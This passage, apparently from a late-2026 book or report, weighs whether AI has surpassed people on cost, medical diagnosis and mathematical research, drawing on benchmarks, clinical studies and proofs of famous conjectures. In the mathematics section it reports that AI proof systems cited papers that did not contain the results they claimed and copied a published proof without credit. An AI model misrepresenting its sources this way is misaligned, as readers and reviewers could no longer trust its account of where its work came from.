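o3 cost about 600 times as much as a person in December 2024. At 13-fold a year, the gap would have closed around the middle of 2027. It closed sooner, because the contest programs of 2026 solved harder puzzles for well under a dollar. Those programs were built for the puzzles, however, and would be no use for most other work. Roodman and Bye measured a slower fall on games and puzzles, of 7- to 10-fold a year.

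Other estimates vary widely. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a range from ninefold to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost per correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Thirteenfold a year is a reasonable middle value, but the cost of a particular task could fall much more slowly.

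A more basic limit is that cheaper AI doesn't make human review cheaper. These estimates include no human checking because benchmarks have answer keys. On GDPval, cutting the price of GPT-5's work 13-fold would save less than two dollars on a result that needs about $220 of reviews. In work like this, the cost objection will last until AI needs fewer reviews or people can do them faster.

### Why spending still rises

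Many customers use the savings to have models think for longer rather than to pay less. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of running the leading models rises between threefold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any fixed score falls. Newer models can often do better on a hard problem by working on it longer, so people who want the best result have a reason to keep spending.

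Company accounts provide similar but less direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes training new models and answering millions of easy questions, so we can't tell from it how much Anthropic spent on the hardest tasks.

The two trends are compatible because they concern different tasks. An AI company can cut the price of last year's achievement while this year's is still very expensive. So at any given time, some of AI's most impressive results will be too expensive for ordinary use, and most of those will be much cheaper a few years later.

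### Capability at any price

People who care about risk or discovery have good reason to ignore cost at first. A scientific result only has to be found once for everyone to use it. A new treatment could therefore be a bargain at $3 million, even though $3,000 is far too much to pay for solving a coloured-grid puzzle. If no person can solve the problem, there is no wage to compare with the AI's cost, so the cost can only be compared with the value of the answer.

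An attacker, too, may need only one success. Suppose it takes $1 million of AI work to find a serious flaw in widely used software. A government could pay that today. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the same search would cost $77,000 after one year and less than $6,000 after two, which many criminals could afford. Even if they fell only 4.7-fold a year, it would cost about $45,000 after two years. A safety test that leaves out expensive methods could miss this danger while there is still time to fix the software.

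When the question is whether AI will replace employees, cost matters from the start. A company with ten thousand routine tasks a year won't pay $3,000 for each when its staff can do them for $300, however good the AI's work is. Chollet and colleagues argue that many problems AI could already automate would cost more to automate than society is willing to pay, because someone has to collect specialist knowledge and build a way to check the results. They expected existing technology to take another five to ten years to spread, even within businesses.

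A high score at any price supports the claim that AI "can do" a job. To support the claim that it "can replace" the people doing that job, each accepted result must cost less than people charge, with checking included. In December 2024, o3 met the first standard on ARC-AGI when compared with the average crowd worker, but it cost several hundred times too much to meet the second. Programs now meet both standards on these puzzles.

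## Has AI surpassed doctors?

A doctor asks about symptoms, examines the patient, chooses tests, reads scans, makes a diagnosis and manages the treatment. Researchers have compared AI with doctors on most of these tasks separately. The evidence is strongest for diagnosing from written information and reading some kinds of scan. It is much weaker for managing treatment and talking to real patients, and none of the main recent studies had an AI examine a patient.

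### How Microsoft simulates a patient

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published Microsoft's study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had explained how the system works in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game that a doctor or an AI can play.

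Each case starts with two or three sentences. One patient is a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, which antibiotics haven't helped. The player can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full published case and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the player was pursuing the wrong diagnosis. The published case includes the correct diagnosis, but doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies found none that gave it away.

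A second model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning treatment would be largely the same as for the true disease. Microsoft's own doctors graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model's grade on five of them, usually because the grade was too strict.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks tests, the third argues against the leading theory, the fourth objects to tests that are poor value and the fifth checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked about this before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. OpenAI's o3, working without these roles, attributed the illness to an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431.

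### What the diagnoses cost

Each visit to the doctor costs $300 in the simulation. A visit covers any number of questions and examination findings, and ends when the player orders a test. Software matches each test to a standard billing code and takes its price from a large US health system's 2023 list. The total leaves out the patient's travel and any pain, risk or delay that a test causes.

Running the AI cost about 15 cents a case, so nearly all the money went to visits and tests. The table shows the results of the 2025 version.

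| Player | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's announcement, King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), reported that the system was up to 85% accurate and more cost-effective than doctors. A reader could easily miss that the 85% version cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. It was cheaper only per correct diagnosis, at about $8,400 compared with $14,900 for the doctors. That comparison assigns no value to a doctor's unsolved cases, although a doctor who can't name a rare disease can still refer the patient to someone who might.

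The cheaper version is more impressive because it beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost. Using the combined panels instead would cost about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. In the *Science* version, a cheaper setting got 81% of the hard cases right at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). These costs are list prices for simulated tests, so a hospital's savings could be quite different.

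### Letting the doctors look things up

The 21 doctors in the 2025 version were generalists, mostly in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. Nori and colleagues barred them from using any outside source, because a search could have found the cases and their answers online. They also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right.

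The *Science* version added results for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet, and a second set of more typical cases from emergency departments. Yildirim (2026) gives the scores in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good at...*

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases, doctors without references | 83.2% | about 22% |
| Very hard published cases, doctors with references | 83.2% | 36.1% |
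| Emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Using references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, which closed less than a quarter of the gap, so most of the AI's lead didn't come from the ban on references. The lead also didn't depend on comparing a simulated panel with doctors who worked alone, since o3 scored 78.6% without the panel.

Nori and colleagues also checked whether the AI might have memorised the published answers. They set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which came out after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. This check is less reassuring for newer models, which may have trained on more of the cases.

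The case mix affected the doctors more than the AI. The doctors did 11 points better on emergency cases than on the very hard ones, while MAI-DxO did three points worse. The gap between them might narrow further among the patients a family doctor sees, many of whom have nothing seriously wrong. None of the published cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose ten in every 1,000 people who complain of tiredness have a rare disease. An AI that detects nine of the ten but also flags 5% of the others would raise about 50 false alarms, each of which could lead to unnecessary tests.

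### What generalists can show about specialists

Generalists don't normally solve cases like these alone. Nori and colleagues give the example of a patient with an undiagnosed cancer, whom a primary care doctor would refer to a cancer specialist for advanced tests. They call it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of cases. In the *Science* version, they say to expect a smaller gap if the AI were compared with specialists.

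How much smaller the gap would be depends partly on whether patients reach the right specialist. Suppose generalists refer 80% of patients correctly, the right specialists solve 90% of those cases, and the wrong specialists solve 30% of the rest. Together they would solve 78%, a little below MAI-DxO. If the right specialists solved all of their cases, the total would be 86%, a little above MAI-DxO. Nobody has run this comparison on Microsoft's cases, so the study doesn't show whether AI diagnoses rare diseases better than a good hospital does.

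The comparison with generalists is still useful because many patients can't easily see anyone else. For a remote clinic with one family doctor, the generalist is the right standard, and the AI does far better than generalists on hard cases.

### Emergency patients and treatment plans

In a second study in *Science*, from April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 model on the records of real emergency patients. According to the magazine Reason, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases at the first assessment, when doctors know least about the patient. Two experienced doctors did so in 55.3% and 50% of cases. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing which came from the AI.

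The study had 76 patients, according to the research firm M3 Global Research, so the scores correspond to 51, 42 and 38 correct diagnoses. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) compared the AI's 67% with "55% for physicians", but 55% was the score of the better of the two doctors. A lead of nine patients over one doctor could be partly luck. The result is consistent with Microsoft's, though, and with another part of the Harvard study, where o1 listed the right disease among its possibilities 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for doctors.

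The same study provides the best recent evidence on managing patients. o1 averaged 89% and doctors 34% on five written cases that asked what to do next. The gap is large, but five cases is a small sample, and the study scored plans rather than their effects on patients. Managing a disease such as diabetes also means adjusting treatment for years as the patient's health and habits change.

epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for doctors, recommends treating such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients. M3 Global Research also describes a study in which models tended to settle on one diagnosis too early when the evidence was uncertain. The researchers concluded that the models weren't ready to make decisions alone. MAI-DxO's third doctor exists to prevent this mistake, and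 Nori and colleagues found that the panel often changed its mind in cases where o3 alone stuck to its first idea.

### Real patients and physical examinations

Microsoft's simulation tests whether an AI asks useful questions, which is only part of taking a history. The gatekeeper answers accurately and in medical language, but real patients forget things, misunderstand the question or hide what embarrasses them. The patient who drank hand sanitizer, for example, might well have denied it.

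Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health AI team, similarly criticized older tests for giving the AI all the facts at once. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The simulation improves on those tests, but the player still gets a reliable answer to every clear question.

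Results with real people are less encouraging. Most patients in a February 2026 *Nature* study struggled to get the expertise they needed from a chatbot, according to Landymore (2026) in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming...* The way people describe their symptoms may be as much of a problem as what the AI knows. But doctors have to deal with unclear descriptions too, so an AI that replaces them must also be able to.

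Microsoft plans to test this at Beth Israel. Patients in the emergency waiting room will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently.

There is no AI performance on physical examination to compare with doctors'. MAI-DxO can request a finding such as abdominal tenderness from the gatekeeper, but in a clinic somebody has to press on the abdomen and notice how the patient reacts.

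### Radiologists with AI

Reading scans is the one part of a doctor's job with a large randomised trial, although the trial didn't compare AI with doctors. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. About 106,000 Swedish women had breast scans, which were read by two radiologists without AI in one group and by radiologists using AI in the other.

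Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Interim results from the trial showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to the news site ecancer. If each scan normally gets two readings, a 44% cut leaves about 1.1 readings per scan, so a single radiologist with AI must have read most of the scans.

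The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, radiologists found 74 at screening and 26 appeared later. In an AI group of the same size, they would have found about 95 at screening and 23 would have appeared later. Most of the gain in the detection rate therefore came from finding extra cancers at screening. Some of those would probably have made the women ill in later years, while others might never have caused harm.

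The trial is strong evidence that radiologists can find more breast cancers with AI while doing much less reading. It can't show whether AI reads scans better than a radiologist, because no group had its scans read by AI alone.

A Mayo Clinic study comes closer to comparing AI with doctors directly. Reason reports that the clinic's AI detected pancreatic cancer on abdominal scans an average of 475 days, and up to three years, before doctors diagnosed it. This resembles the first chapter's example of an AI that finds a cancer no doctor can see, and here the patients' later diagnoses confirmed the AI's findings. Pancreatic cancer is rare, however, so whether such an AI would be useful for screening depends on how often it wrongly flags healthy people.

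### The American Medical Association's objection

In August 2026 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) published an article that went much further than any of these studies. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla wrote it, and MATR's *AI Has Human Doctors Asking* (2026) gives its title as "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Physicians as the Best Medical Care?"

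A review of hundreds of studies argues that AI already beats doctors at five basic tasks, including getting information from patients, diagnosing them and managing chronic disease. For the thinking parts of medicine, it argues, "AI-alone medical care is likely to be better" than care from doctors, with or without AI. It predicts that the gap will grow as AI improves and doctors who depend on it lose their skills.

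John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments. He said others, such as the *Nature* study of patients and chatbots, contradicted the conclusion. Whyte sees potential in AI but wants a doctor to be in charge of each patient's care. In a framework on AI published that month, the AMA also insisted that doctors remain central, as Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

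According to *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Emanuel replied that the article was a prediction about four years ahead, when AI would be far more advanced. In September, Emanuel (2026) co-wrote an opinion piece with a narrower claim in its title, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*.

That answer deals with only part of the objection. A forecast for 2030 doesn't need proof from today's clinics, and one limited to "some medical tasks" seems very likely to come true. But the article also claimed that AI is already ahead on five tasks. Whyte makes a good point about that claim, because the evidence on real conversations and long-term care is too weak to support it for those tasks. The evidence on diagnosis is stronger, because the Harvard study used real records and blinded graders.

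The most surprising claim is that a doctor's involvement could make an AI's work worse. Suppose the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases. A doctor who reviews its answers corrects a share $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones. The two together do better than the AI alone only if

$$r(1-a) > s\,a$$

Suppose a doctor corrects half of an AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the doctor improves the results as long as he changes fewer than one in eight right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 98% of the time, he must do so for fewer than one in 98. So as AI improves, doctors have to become much more careful about overruling it. Meanwhile, they may be getting worse at it. Yildirim mentions a 2025 study in which doctors who had relied on AI during colonoscopies did worse without it than they had before they started using it.

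The claim could therefore become true for diagnosis, but the mammography trial can't support it. Radiologists were involved in both groups, and the group that also had AI did better.

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, the physician Robert Wachter (2026) agrees that AI will eventually be able to make sense of a messy real case. He objects instead that the *JAMA* article pays too little attention to what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, which he argues patients will continue to value. This is partly a disagreement about how to divide up the job. The *JAMA* article's main claim covers only the thinking parts of medicine, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that AI could replace a doctor. But a patient who mainly wants the correct diagnosis may care little about the rest of a doctor's job.

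### Testing for medical "superintelligence"

Microsoft used the word "superintelligence" in the titles of both its announcements, the one by King and Nori and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). A paper in *Nature Medicine* argues that current benchmarks can't support that label. According to GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026), the researchers want the systems to undergo standardised tests of particular tasks that reflect the complexity of real medical work before hospitals use them.

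Microsoft's simulation goes some way towards this, since the AI has to gather its own information and pay for its tests. It still lacks ordinary patients, specialists to compare with and any measure of whether patients get better. The planned hospital study would add ordinary patients.

Testing AI on each medical task separately would also make it harder to present a result on diagnosis as evidence about medicine as a whole. But separate tests can't show how well an AI handles a whole consultation, where a poorly taken history can lead to the wrong diagnosis and treatment. Waiting for perfect tests also has a drawback, because a patient with no access to a specialist might benefit from a good second opinion now.

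### Claims that fit the evidence

| Part of the work | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing | AI is far better than individual generalists at diagnosing difficult simulated cases, and better on more typical emergency cases. |
| Choosing tests | In the same simulation, AI reaches many more correct diagnoses than generalists without spending more on tests. |
| Reading scans | Radiologists with AI detect more breast cancers at screening than two radiologists without it. |
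| Managing treatment | An early version of o1 planned the next steps better than doctors in five written cases. |
| Taking a history | AI asks useful questions of a simulated patient who answers accurately. There is no good evidence that it does better than doctors with real patients. |
| Examining patients | No evidence. |

Most of the language models tested here are at least a year old, so AI's lead in diagnosis has probably grown since. Newer models may also be better at treatment and history-taking than the table suggests, but someone would have to test them with patients to find out.

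## Has AI surpassed mathematicians?

Proofs are easier to judge than treatments, because a mathematician can check one without waiting for a patient to recover. But proving things is only part of mathematics, which divides roughly into solving competition problems, proving or refuting existing conjectures, choosing questions, building theory (the definitions and methods that later proofs rely on) and explaining results. In the last months of 2026, AI settled existing conjectures at a pace no mathematician has matched. There is much less evidence about how well it chooses questions and builds theory, and it often explains its results badly.

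### Full marks at the Olympiad

A year after Google's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got full marks at the 2026 contest, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

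The two systems therefore beat 659 contestants and tied with the other seven, the top 1%, who also got full marks. Nobody can score higher, so the contest can't show whether AI is better than those seven. The contestants are also still at school, and the organisers choose problems that they know have short solutions. FrontierMath's harder problems have known answers too, and the best model now solves nearly all of them. To learn more, researchers need to test AI on problems from current research.

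### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, tests AI on such problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June 2026 round. Mathematicians supplied ten problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They first tried the problems on several public models, which solved none.

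Four systems then had 24 hours each, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Academic teams had built the other three as *harnesses*, software that calls public models many times and checks their work. Thirty experts graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced them. The possible ratings were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, and the first two counted as passes. A mistake was minor if the expert would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without a second review.

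Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one AI system. One of the seven, about a type of random equation, had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. An AI system solved it with a new method that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work.

The solutions also had faults that a good mathematician would avoid. Many explained the routine steps in great detail but skimmed over the hardest one, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. On one problem, three systems adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz. One of them copied parts of it almost line by line, including its labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a person who submitted such work would have been flagged for plagiarism.

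Nature reported that the models fell short of top mathematicians' problem-solving skills, and Husain's (2026) headline went further: *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. But no outside mathematician took the test. Humans had a perfect record because only solved problems qualified, as with the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That record also combines the work of ten sets of authors, who worked in their own fields for a few hours to several months. Hardly anyone could solve seven problems from so many fields in a day, so a single mathematician under the same conditions would probably have lost to the best system. The test does show that AI was less dependable than specialists who had plenty of time.

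By October the systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reports that each of ten new problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages, could be solved by at least one system. The harness ProofCouncil and OpenAI's latest model each solved two more problems than in June. The table shows what each solved problem cost.

| System | June | Cost per solved problem | October | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
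| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | $455 | 9 of 10 | $210 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 | $23 | 7 of 10 | $5 |

These costs don't include grading. In June, thirty experts met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. As with GDPval's professional tasks, checking the work cost far more than producing it.

### The proofs of late 2026

A computer can do much of this checking if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets software verify every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but that is a much smaller job. The formal statement of one major result from October is nine lines long, while the paper proving it has 199 pages.

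First Proof tests only public systems. Meanwhile, the companies' unreleased models were solving problems that nobody had solved before. The table lists some of the best-known results.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Source of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses refuted | Internal Anthropic model; two computer scientists improved the result |
| 6 October | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis and Unique Games Conjecture proved, with hundreds of other results | Internal OpenAI model |
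| Late October | Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | OpenAI model |
| Early November | Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved | A startup using an internal Anthropic model |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis proved | An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude |
| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem settled by a counterexample | Internal Anthropic model |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved | Internal OpenAI model |

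The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which thin out as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any number $x$, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$, so the hypothesis limits the error to roughly $10^{12}$. Before October, nobody could prove a limit of the form $x^k$ for any $k$ below 1. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the quasi-Riemann result lowered the limit to roughly $x^{7/8}$, or $10^{21}$ in this example. The full hypothesis was proved six weeks later, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it.

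3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The standard method takes about $n^2$ steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems have no fast solution either. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent to 1.9992. This saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, so the result has little practical use, but it matters because it shows that the assumption was false. The same paper lowers the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

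The invariant subspace problem asks whether every operation in a broad class on infinite-dimensional spaces must keep some smaller space within itself. The answer is no. Anthropic's counterexample fills only five pages, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes OpenAI's six papers on the Poincaré problem, which construct four-dimensional spaces that match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

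### Why these results need no human baseline

Most of the comparisons in earlier chapters depended on who the people were and how long they had, but one based on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not. Mathematicians had worked on it since 1859 with no time limit and any tools they liked, and all of them had failed. The whole profession's union score, the strictest human standard, was therefore zero. There is also no human answer key to dispute.

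One such success isn't enough to call the solver superhuman, because Grigori Perelman also did what everyone before him had failed to do when he proved the original Poincaré conjecture in 2002–2003. AI stands out for the number of its results and the range of fields they cover. No mathematician has settled major questions in number theory, topology and computer science within ten weeks.

A problem may be open only because few experts have tried to solve it. Thousands of people have tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a minor conjecture about a sequence of whole numbers may have had no serious attempts. Solving a conjecture like that shows that AI can do original work, but a competent mathematician might have solved it in a week.

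### How many problems were tried?

Announcements of solved problems usually leave out the failures. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao raised this concern and three others: undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance, and solutions that partly exist in earlier papers. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, is designed to address all but the last. It contains 68 questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per question. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none.

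*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) and OpenAI's October 6 release also give the number of problems tried.

| Problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems (Chaudhuri) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Conjectures about number sequences (Chaudhuri) | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's release, including partial solutions | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
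| OpenAI's release, full solutions only | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, best model | 68 | 2 | 3% |

At these low rates, an AI given an open problem will probably fail, but the rates don't show that people are better, because people had solved none of these problems. The Erdős benchmark is also harder than the older lists, because Bloom chose interesting, difficult problems that nobody, including earlier AI systems, had solved.

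Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each OpenAI result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. Even $17,000 is only a few months' pay for a junior mathematician. The quasi-Riemann proof, the most famous result, probably cost much more, because OpenAI said it didn't come from its standard procedure.

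Evidence of AI's failures can also go out of date quickly. When OpenAI announced ten solved problems in August, its researcher Noam Brown said it had tried other major problems without success. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes him as regretting that there were no Millennium Prize problems yet. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved less than four months later.

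### What people contributed

People gave the model very little guidance on most of the October results. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that the model usually worked as a single agent from a single prompt. Only 21% of the release consists of counterexamples, so the model did more than search for those. But OpenAI's staff chose the 4,000 problems, which other people had already stated.

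The Riemann proof involved much more human work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, who had been interested in the problem since he was a student, steered the search. He started in a simpler mathematical setting and moved to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

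Together, Alpöge and Claude did what mathematicians without AI had failed to do for 167 years. This doesn't show whether Claude could have found the proof with a less expert partner, or whether Alpöge could have finished it without Claude's suggestion. To find out, someone would have to give the same model only the problem, many times, and count the successes, although any model trained after November may have seen the solution.

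For 3SUM, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Their work improved the result, but the model's proof had already refuted the hypothesis.

### Choosing questions and building theory

Every result in the table of late-2026 proofs answers a question that people had asked, so the proofs aren't evidence that AI is better than people at choosing what to work on. They aren't evidence that AI asks bad questions either, because only questions asked long ago have had time to become famous open problems.

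Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions and frameworks. Experts could rate a mix of unlabeled conjectures from AI and mathematicians. That would measure whether the conjectures look interesting today, but the value of some of the best conjectures becomes clear only after decades of work.

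The evidence on building theory is a little better. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who has worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, thinks the main innovation in OpenAI's proof is a new *code*, a way of writing information so that errors show up. She also found smaller ideas in the proof that are interesting in their own right. Leech and colleagues note that the quasi-Riemann proof contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, though they consider its originality modest.

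These are real inventions, but AI made them to prove one particular statement. A theory has to be useful for other problems too. Four other papers in OpenAI's release already cite the quasi-Riemann result, which shows that the theorem is useful but not necessarily that its methods are. Mathematicians will need some years to find out which of the new methods are worth keeping.

### Explaining a proof that nobody can read

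Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. His attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). At 50 pages a day, it would take almost 14 years to read. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they also want to know why.

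People are working to explain these results. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1. Experts worked through the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks of its release, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The Unique Games proof took longer. Moshkovitz and her colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, spent several weeks on it with help from GPT-6 Astra. Her three-hour lecture still had to leave out part of the argument.

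First Proof's October results show the same weakness on smaller problems. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for clarity of writing. But in June, referees thought one of ChatGPT's solutions was perhaps slightly clearer than a typical human one. Human papers can be hard to follow too, and nobody has graded AI and human papers on the same scale without knowing which were which. We therefore don't know how far AI is behind the average mathematician, though it is clearly behind the good expositors who are now explaining its proofs.

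### What mathematicians make of it

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this wave of results "the Mathocalypse" in the title of an October 2026 post. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), he writes that when AI proved the conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, he felt satisfied to have been right, awestruck, and disappointed that people hadn't got there first. He thinks they very likely would have with some more years. If so, AI's advantage on that problem was speed. People are now the bottleneck in explaining results, and Aaronson is tired by the endless stream of solutions and wonders when anyone will have time to digest them.

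djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, argues that AI has become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. That claim fits the evidence because it covers only this part of mathematics. The post also explains why mathematicians may find the change harder to accept than Go players did. Go players can still compete with one another, but a theorem stays proved, so nobody else can be the first to prove it. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes a mix of feelings about one of the August results, which solved a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a student. Romero writes that mathematicians are watching their field die, which would follow only if proving stated conjectures were the whole field.

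Willison (2026) recounts that in June, Tao expected people to keep the creative parts of mathematics while AI did most of the technical work, in what he called "big mathematics". The later proofs make that division harder to defend, because Claude's suggestion to Alpöge and the new code in the Unique Games proof were both creative steps. People may keep choosing the questions, but creativity is no longer a good way to distinguish their part from AI's.

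Abouzaid and colleagues come closest to saying that AI has not touched the central part of mathematics. They argue that finding good conjectures and the right concepts is at least as important as proving things. If they are right, the proofs of late 2026 are little evidence of how good AI is at half or more of the subject. But they also point out that tests for this work are lacking, and without one nobody can show that mathematicians are still ahead at it either.

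In *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objects to the whole effort, complaining that mathematicians never asked for it and that OpenAI ignored advice not to test advanced problems on internal models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release drew on recommendations from the same advisory group. The association is disputing who should decide what mathematics is for, which doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. But if the purpose is for people to understand mathematics, a 17-million-line proof achieves only part of it.

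## Is "better than humans" a useful standard at all?

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an achievement regardless of how well people could do on the same problem. Most of AI's work can't be checked independently in this way, so researchers usually compare it with people's work. Some want to make that comparison more precise, while others would rather measure something else.

### Grading performance and breadth

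*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a grid instead of a single "human-level" threshold. One axis grades performance, and the other separates narrow systems from general ones. From level 2 upwards, the grid compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in it.

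| Level | Performance | Narrow examples from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
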